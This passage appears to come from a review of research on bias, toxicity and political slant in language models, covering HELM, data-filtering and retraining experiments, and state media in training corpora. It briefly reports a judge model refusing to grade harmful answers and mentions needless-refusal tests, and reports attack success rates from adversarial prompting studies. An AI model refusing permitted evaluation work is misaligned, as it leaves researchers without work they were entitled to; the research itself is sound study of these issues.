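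A third set of prompts, BOLD, consists of the first six to nine words of Wikipedia passages that mention a profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. On these prompts, only one model, a 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT, produced toxic text more than 1 percent of the time, at 1.8 percent. The prompt therefore mattered more than the model, as it had in 2020, so a single toxicity rate for a model means little without a description of the prompts.

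### Stereotypes in the BBQ test

To test for stereotypes, Liang and colleagues used BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics such as age, religion and disability. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, give an example in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing. The model must say who probably planted the bomb, choosing from the Christian, the Muslim and "I don't know". Nothing in the text points to either person, so the right answer is "I don't know", and a model that picks the Muslim is relying on a stereotype. Other versions add a sentence that makes one of the two people the right answer. The test also includes harmless questions, such as who was running for cover, to check whether a model tends to name one group whatever the question.

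OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 89.5 percent of the questions correctly. T0++ came second with 48.4 percent and the Microsoft and Nvidia model third with 44.9 percent. No other model reached 40 percent, and guessing would give about 33 percent. In ambiguous cases, the errors of these top three models tended to follow social stereotypes, most strongly for text-davinci-002. The errors of all the other models tended to go against those stereotypes.

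Liang and colleagues call this relationship very striking and consider the most accurate models the most concerning. A less alarming reading is that a model has to understand a question before it can apply a stereotype to it. Models that score close to chance are mostly guessing, so their lack of stereotyped answers doesn't show that they are less biased. The pattern also depends on three models, only one of which did well on the test.

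The results for unambiguous cases raise further doubts because the errors of all 30 models ran against the stereotypes, which surprised the researchers. It is hard to see why models from 12 organisations would all share this bias, and a quirk of the questions or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation. The format of a multiple-choice test can also change the results greatly. On a different test, OPT was right 79.1 percent of the time when the researchers presented each answer separately and 30.2 percent when they listed the answers together.

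### Worse results for some groups

HELM's clearest evidence of a disadvantage for one group comes from tweets. The researchers measured how well each model predicted about 830,000 tweets that an earlier project had classed as African American English and 7.3 million that it had classed as White English. They scored the models in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to reconstruct each byte of text (roughly one character), so lower is better. The largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, had the best results, with 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English. At these rates, OPT gave five characters of African American English about an eighth of the probability it gave five characters of White English.

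Every model did worse on the African American English tweets. This fits the finding of Deas and colleagues that the dialect is rare in pretraining corpora, but it does not prove that rarity is the cause. Tweets with more unusual spellings and abbreviations would be harder to predict even for a model trained equally on both varieties, and HELM includes no such model for comparison.

The researchers found smaller differences between other groups. Models predicted English from the United States and East Africa better than English from India and Hong Kong, and they did slightly worse on text by women than on text by men.

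Models' accuracy in judging whether online comments were toxic also varied with the group mentioned. A model from Anthropic correctly judged 62.8 percent of comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7 percent of those that mentioned Muslims. OPT was right about half the time for comments mentioning either Black or White people, no better than chance. The researchers then added misspellings and extra spaces, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both with and without these changes. OPT's accuracy fell to 24.3 percent for comments mentioning White people and 8.8 percent for those mentioning Black people. Guessing at random both times would give 25 percent, so these small changes seem to have reversed most of OPT's answers for comments mentioning Black people.

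### Why the output does not reveal the cause

Many different corpora could lead to the same output. Suppose a model writes "he" in 100 percent of sentences that begin "The doctor said that". The corpus may contain hardly any female doctors, or it may have "he" in 55 percent of such sentences and "she" in 45 percent, since software that always picks the most probable next word would then write "he" every time. Post-training could then move the figure in either direction.

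Models trained on the same corpus can also perform differently. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both trained on The Pile, were among the best models at predicting the tweets and the national varieties of English. Anthropic's model and the one from Microsoft and Nvidia were also trained on The Pile, but they did worse than some models that were not.

OPT shows that a bias is hard to trace even when the developers know what is in the corpus. Meta built the model as an open counterpart to GPT-3 of the same size. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a corpus of about 180 billion tokens from books, news, parts of The Pile and Reddit comments. They kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit discussion.

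The OPT team tested the model on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, generating 25 continuations for each. OPT had a higher toxicity rate than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The team suspected that unmoderated social media text had made the model more familiar with toxic language, and so both better at detecting it and more likely to write it. This explanation is reasonable, since OPT was trained on many Reddit comments, which contain plenty of insults, but the team's other tests give it mixed support.

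| Test | A higher score means | GPT-3 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | More preference for stereotypes | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | More preference for stereotypes | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| Detecting hate speech, no examples given | Better detection | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples given, yes or no | Better detection | 0.354 | 0.759 |

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both measure whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to alternatives. OPT was slightly more stereotyped than GPT-3 on CrowS-Pairs and slightly less on StereoSet. The Meta team attributed the CrowS-Pairs result to Reddit comments in the training data, but OPT had been trained on the same comments when it did better on StereoSet. Liang and colleagues used neither test because other researchers had found serious faults in both.

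Zhang and colleagues at Meta offer a second explanation for the hate speech results. They could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's online service, which may have included safety controls that the original model lacked. Those controls could also have lowered GPT-3's toxicity. GPT-3's score for detecting hate speech fell from 0.628 to 0.354 when the prompt included examples, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the service more than a difference in the two models' training data.

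HELM's results do not clearly repeat the toxicity gap, either. Liang and colleagues name eight models that produced toxic text in at least 10 percent of outputs after toxic prompts, and these include GPT-3 but no version of OPT. This does not refute the Meta team's result, because the two teams generated and counted the continuations differently and Perspective's scores changed over time. But the difference between the models may depend on the test, and one would want to know that it is stable before looking for its cause in the data. Zhang and colleagues did not train OPT again without the Reddit comments, which would have tested directly whether the comments caused the difference.

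### Groups, languages and politics that HELM left out

HELM's word counts cover only two genders and three racial groups. They leave out non-binary people, religions, nationalities, disabled people and older people. BBQ covers several of these groups, but it uses multiple-choice questions rather than text that a model writes. Liang and colleagues list further gaps, including social class, caste in India and the difference between native and non-native speakers of English. They also acknowledge that the validity of their bias measures "has largely not been verified".

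All the scenarios were in English. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *CLEVA*, applied HELM's seven measures and two new ones to 23 models that handle Chinese. GPT-4 was the most accurate but among the worst for gender bias, while most open models showed little. Li and colleagues attributed this to the open models' shorter answers. That explanation is doubtful if they used HELM's formula, because it compares shares, which do not shrink when a text gets shorter, and small samples tend to raise the score. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, extended the project to Arabic in *HELM Arabic* (2025).

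None of HELM's measures concerns political leaning, though political subjects appear in two places. BOLD includes prompts about political ideologies, but HELM scores the continuations only for toxicity. In a test of disinformation, models had to write social media posts urging religious groups to vote Democratic, to vote Republican or not to vote. People then rated whether the posts suited the audience, served the goal and were divisive, but nobody measured whether the models argued better for one party than for the other.

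### From counting words to testing refusals

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that would grow as models changed, but it entered "maintenance mode" on 1 June 2026, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The existing results stay public, but systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that the centre no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards. Liang and colleagues published all the models' outputs, so researchers can still score them with another classifier after Perspective API closes.

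The HELM Safety leaderboard, which began in November 2024 with 24 models, is the project's closest successor to the 2022 measures of bias and toxicity. Of its five tests, one (BBQ) measures discrimination, and the other four mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. None of them counts gendered words or surnames. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, replaced Perspective for scoring harmful output. Both were also among the models tested, so each scored some of its own answers.

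Using language models as judges created a new kind of error. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of one model's most harmful answers, it graded only 73 percent of them, mostly because it refused to grade the others, while GPT-4o graded all of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models from the October 2025 version of the HELM Safety leaderboard. HarmBench, the hardest of the benchmark's five tests, measures whether a model resists requests for help with things like fraud and harassment.

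| Model | BBQ accuracy | HarmBench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

In 2022, only one model in 30 scored above 50 percent on BBQ. By late 2025, all six of these models scored at least 93 percent, and the average score depended mostly on HarmBench. DeepSeek R1 matched GPT-5 on BBQ but finished well behind it overall. BBQ scores no longer distinguish good models from one another. High scores show that current models seldom choose a stereotyped answer to this kind of question. They are weaker evidence about prejudice in general, because BBQ has been public since 2021 and developers may have trained their models on its questions, deliberately or not. Scores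 are also high on XSTest, the part of the leaderboard that checks for needless refusals, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks it as saturated.

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving language model safety, found 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024. Few had become standard. Kaiyom and colleagues cite an earlier count, which found that developers and evaluators had used only 12 of 102 such benchmarks on the leading models by March 2024. *SafetyPrompts* also found a clear lack of non-English datasets and of tests that resemble real use. HELM's core scenarios were an attempt at realistic tests, but the leaderboard that followed went back to prompts written to provoke a bad answer.

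## Experiments that change the training data

Training experiments are the strongest test of whether a skew in the data causes a skew in the model. They show that removing toxic text makes a base model less toxic, and that changing the pronouns in its training data weakens its stereotypes about jobs. Researchers disagree about whether removing toxic text still helps once a model goes through post-training. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that people use.

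### What retraining can prove and what it costs

In a retraining experiment only the text changes, so any difference between the models must come from the text or from chance. Chance matters because each model starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. To separate the two effects, researchers can train several copies with different seeds. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* follows ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model for this purpose, but most experiments have only one or two copies per dataset.

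The reason is the computing time needed to train large models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reported this time for a family of models trained on about 300 billion tokens each. The 410-million-parameter model took 2,540 GPU-hours, the 1.4-billion one 7,120 and the 12-billion one 72,300. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 115 times as much as the largest Pythia model, or about 8 million GPU-hours, and an experiment needs at least two such models.

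Some researchers save money by using small models, stopping training early or changing only the last part of the training text. Others start from a finished base model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters to test a way of detoxifying a dataset, but these models had already been trained on other text. Experiments on already trained models can show what new text adds, but not what the models would have been like without the earlier text.

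### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, all with the same design and number of training steps. For the toxicity experiments, they scored the documents in C4 and The Pile with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with its usual blocklist, and tested the blocklist separately. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

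They measured toxic output by the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, a measure Gehman and colleagues had introduced, and by the average share of toxic answers to prompts about gender, race and religion. They also trained each model further on labelled examples to test how well it could recognise toxic text. The table gives the results for C4.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic answers, identity prompts | Change in recognition |
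|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | n/a |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% |
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −1.8% |

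Stricter filters made the models less toxic on all three measures. Filtering The Pile had a smaller effect. The strictest filter lowered the toxicity probability from 44.4 to 31.4 percent on non-toxic prompts and from 88.9 to 78.5 percent on toxic ones.

Stricter filters also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, but the evidence for this is weaker. The large loss at a threshold of 0.3 comes mainly from DynaHate, a set of posts designed to be hard for classifiers. On its most difficult round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a set of subtler statements about minorities, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Smaller losses, of a point or two on a single test, could be noise, because Longpre and colleagues report two different scores for the unfiltered C4 model on the same recognition test, 91.2 and 93.1.

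A threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of C4, although other audits found only 2 to 6 percent of its documents toxic. The 24 percent is probably a share of the text rather than of the documents. C4's blocklist removed 21.4 percent here, which is close to the 21 percent of tokens that Dodge and colleagues found it removed and far above their figure of 7.6 percent of documents. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, so removing them would delete a larger share of the text than of the documents. Even so, a filter that deletes a quarter of the text must delete a lot of harmless writing, and that loss may explain some of the damage.

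The models trained on filtered text also did worse on general question answering, by 2.0 percent at a threshold of 0.5. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less data could be the cause. But one of their quality filters left slightly less of C4 (73 percent) and improved question answering by 1.2 percent, so it also matters which text a filter removes.

That quality filter raised the share of toxic answers to identity prompts from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. One likely reason is that the filter favours text that resembles books, which often contain swearing and sex. Removing books from The Pile lowered the researchers' combined measure of toxic output by 6.2 percent, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2 percent.

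*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied very small models trained on text in which 3.39 percent of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping all of these sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences, a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked, harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so removing toxic sentences in particular helped, at least in models of this size. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten text contained Llama's own biases.

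### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two copies of each model.

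Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents ideas internally. Each idea roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more ideas than independent directions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap, or entanglement, of idea i as its largest cosine similarity with any other idea, ignoring the sign:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

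Here v(i) and v(j) are directions of length one. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for medicine, for example, then suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare kind of sequence had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added more examples of that kind. They expected that adding toxic text to a language model's training data would likewise reduce the entanglement of toxicity.

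Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Simple classifiers were slightly but significantly better at detecting toxicity from the internal values of the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than from those of the model trained on C4 alone.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic using supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), direct preference optimisation or DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and steering (pushing the model's internal activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text). In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

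| 4chan share | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 10% | Fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 0% | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
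| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After DPO, it was much less toxic than the clean model, with almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the 4chan model only a small advantage. The DPO result is the strongest in the paper because DPO is a common post-training method.

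The steering results depend on the toxicity test. Comparing models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering degrades its language more. When steering degrades the models' language about equally, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but little or no better on RealToxicityPrompts.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to make them produce harmful content. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 77 times on the 4chan model and 92 times on the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

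The experiment does not show that toxicity itself caused the benefit. Text from 4chan is also informal, argumentative and full of slang, while C4 is mostly edited web pages. A model trained with 10 percent polite forum posts might have gained some of the same benefit, but the researchers did not train one. They describe their finding as a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for a study of 1-billion-parameter models and one extreme source.

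### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5 and tested several ways of using the harmful pages to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they trained each model on school mathematics problems to test how well the safety training lasted, since even harmless further training can weaken it.

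The table gives the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the finished model complied with) and the average score on nine tests of general ability. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
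| Plus dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% | not given separately |
| Plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. This explanation may be right, but the difference is only five percentage points, and the model saw harmful requests during post-training. Their scoring method also used the higher of two classifiers' scores and tended to rate harmless pages as less safe than they were, so the "safest" set excluded harmless text as well.

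The larger improvements came from adding new text rather than from keeping toxic text. The refusal dialogues resemble what developers normally use in post-training. When the researchers also marked unsafe passages with a warning token and steered the model away from producing that token, the attack success rate fell to about 8 percent.

Rewriting can also remove historical details. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent. The parent explains that lynchings were "a very painful part of our history" and mentions racism, but the part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out the town, the year and the fact that the victims were Black. A corpus full of such rewrites could be gentler but less informative about the people who suffered.

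Maini and colleagues want every dataset to come with a "data safety report card". The card gives the distribution of safety scores in a sample and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens, in 14 categories. This would be more useful than the vague descriptions of filtering that many developers publish. But the phrase counts don't distinguish abuse from discussion of it, and the scores depend on the classifier. In an early trial, Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 4 to an article about automatic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The card also doesn't cover a corpus's political leaning or which groups it mentions.

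### Whether to remove toxic text

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Longpre et al. and Li et al. both found that a base model trained on more toxic text writes more toxic text, and Welbl et al. found the same with filtered versions of C4. The case for filtering is strong for a base model that people will use without further training.

The disagreement arises from post-training, because the 4chan models' advantage appears only after DPO, steering or a similar treatment. Longpre and colleagues did not test their models' toxic output after any such treatment. They did anticipate the argument, however, recommending that developers use pretraining to help models recognise toxicity because later methods can reduce toxic output.

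The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model can explain how to commit fraud in polite language. Their result for the safest pages therefore does not contradict the finding that filtering reduces toxic wording.

Keeping some toxic text seems reasonable if a model will go through thorough post-training, especially if the developer labels that text. Discarding a quarter of a corpus to remove a few percent of abuse seems hard to justify. But the evidence for deliberately adding toxic text is limited. Current assistants also get much more post-training than the models in these experiments, which could make differences in pretraining text matter less. None of the main tests in the three studies covers African American English, so they do not show whether filtering harms the speakers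 whose text it removes.

### Swapping pronouns

The Pythia models allow a more precise experiment, because their makers published the exact order of each model's training text. Biderman and colleagues started from saved copies of the models and repeated the last 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens) on the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried the last 21 percent.

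To measure stereotypes, they adapted WinoBias into multiple-choice questions. A typical question gives a sentence about a mover and a librarian and asks whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The swap lowered the score for models of every size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, most clearly in the larger models. The models became only slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

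This is convincing evidence that pronouns in the training text affect a model's choice of pronouns, but weaker evidence about stereotypes. The experiment only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so the models saw almost no masculine pronouns at the end of their training. A model that learned to answer "her" every time would score about 0.5 on a balanced set of questions and would appear unbiased. This explanation fits the largest model less well, since its score fell below 0.5.

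*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more targeted version of the experiment with a newer family of models. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions, then compared the models' accuracy on sentences that follow a stereotype with their accuracy on sentences that go against it. In both sizes of model tested, the gap shrank for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. A general preference for "she" would probably shrink one gap and widen the other, so this result is better evidence that the models' associations between jobs and gender had changed. The model with 1 billion parameters started with more bias than the other and lost more of it.

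*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that bias appears early in pretraining and then levels off. Biderman and colleagues still reduced the measured bias by changing only the data used at the end of training. Developers may therefore be able to correct some biases without retraining a model from the beginning, though removing nearly every "he" from the data would produce a poor model of English.

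### Training on partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of political text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected six sets of text of about the same size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning Reddit posts, with the non-political forums serving as the centre. They removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful, then trained copies of GPT-2 and RoBERTa further on each set, a method called continued pretraining. RoBERTa is a 2019 model that fills gaps in text, and its standard version has about 125 million parameters.

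The study measured each model's political views with the 62 statements of the Political Compass. This online test places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled the gap in a sentence such as "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model judged whether the response agreed with it.

The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (moderately conservative) to −3.03 (moderately liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for Reddit posts. Training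 RoBERTa on more text and for more passes did not push it to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider the test's statements vague and its scoring unclear. Their second set of tests is more useful because it concerns practical tasks. They trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and false claims, using the same labelled examples for each model. The table gives the hate speech scores for some of the targeted groups, and higher scores are better.

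| Target of hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right-leaning versions were better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. Most of the gaps are between one and three points, and some could be due to chance.

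The effect was larger for false claims. Accuracy, averaged over true and false claims, was 88.8 percent for the original RoBERTa, 88.6 percent after training on left-leaning news and 86.0 percent after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. Models also tended to miss more false claims from sources that shared their political leaning. In one pair of examples, the left-leaning versions missed a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills and the right-leaning versions missed a false claim about Donald Trump and crime, while the original model detected both.

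The researchers also combined the partisan versions into a group that decides together. The group scored 90.9 percent on false claims, better than the best single partisan version. The researchers credit the range of political views, but combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics. The right comparison would have been a group of equally varied non-partisan models.

These results show that political text without open hatred can change how a model treats different groups. Like the GPT-2 experiment by Gehman and colleagues, they concern the text a model is trained on last, so they cannot show how much a two-to-one ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents matters when those documents are scattered through a whole corpus.

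### The same data with a different training objective

Data is not the only cause of a model's bias. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models called Ettin, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair have the same size and learned from the same text. One, a decoder, learned to predict the next word, as chatbots do. The other, an encoder, learned to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap.

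In a test of gender bias, encoders and decoders trained on identical text chose pronouns differently, so a count of "he" and "she" in the corpus could not have predicted both results. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because only an encoder can use the words after a gap, and researchers have to score pronouns differently for the two kinds of model. But these differences are part of how the models work, and two developers could still train on one corpus and get different biases.

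Feng and colleagues found that BERT and related models were more socially conservative than the GPT models, and suggested that this was because BERT had learned from older books and GPT from more liberal web pages. But BERT is also an encoder and GPT a decoder, and the findings of Weller and colleagues make it plausible that some of the difference comes from the training objective. Only retraining both kinds of model on the same text could show how much.

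## State media, post-training and the origin of political slant

A model could pick up a political slant from its pretraining corpus, post-training or both. Two papers from May 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that governments already influence chatbots by controlling the news that ends up in training data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compare base models with their chat versions and conclude that bias for or against countries begins in post-training. The results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, because the teams put different questions to different kinds of model.

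### Chinese state media in a web corpus

China's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print, and the app Xuexi Qiangguo offers articles from approved sources. Waight and colleagues collected about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from the app, and call both sets "state-coordinated media". They searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article.

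The Chinese part of the corpus contained 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 percent of its total. Among documents with political keywords, such as Xi Jinping's name or the words for a party congress, the rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 percent. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had reached the corpus through other websites.

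Waight and colleagues point out that these matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it sets text copied anywhere on the web against pages hosted on a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Two research assistants checked a sample of the matches. Among pairs just above the similarity threshold, one found signs of copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, and some of those passages may be stock official phrases. This first study shows that state-written wording is common in one open corpus, especially in documents about politics. It does not show that any company trained a model on that text, or that the text affects a model's answers.

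The second study looks for traces of the same wording in commercial models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest, allowing for small differences. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

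Waight and colleagues tested whether models complete slogans because the endings are easy to guess. They estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes memorisation the better explanation. But a model could have memorised a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it, and remembering a sentence doesn't mean adopting its point of view.

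### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six that changes a model's training data. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of a single type: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general web text from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 given only the post-training.

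After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. All three kinds of text shifted its answers in that direction, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The original model and the one trained on general web text both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

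The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most informative part, because both were in the same language and covered similar subjects. It suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news in general. The effect was weaker in other languages but still considerable in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

Waight and colleagues stress that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Llama 2 had previously been trained on very little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could easily dominate what it learned about Chinese politics. The articles also came last in training, when new text tends to have the most influence, and the partisan retraining by Feng and colleagues has the same limitation. All the added text was scripted news, whereas 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX contained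 state-coordinated wording. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media influences commercial models, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent, close to chance, for other questions.

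With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China was 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

This pattern fits the theory, but it has other possible causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without a government script. Waight and colleagues recognise this as the main difficulty. A company's post-training may also work differently in Chinese, or a model may infer where the user lives and adjust its answers to suit. The control questions rule out only the simplest alternative, that models are more positive about everything in Chinese.

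The fifth study repeats the comparison with real users' questions, 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the difference doesn't come from the researchers' own wording. The study doesn't measure whether such answers change anyone's opinion. In the logs, people asking political questions most often wanted text for a school essay or a work task, so some of the slant may pass into documents that other people read.

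### Media freedom in 37 countries

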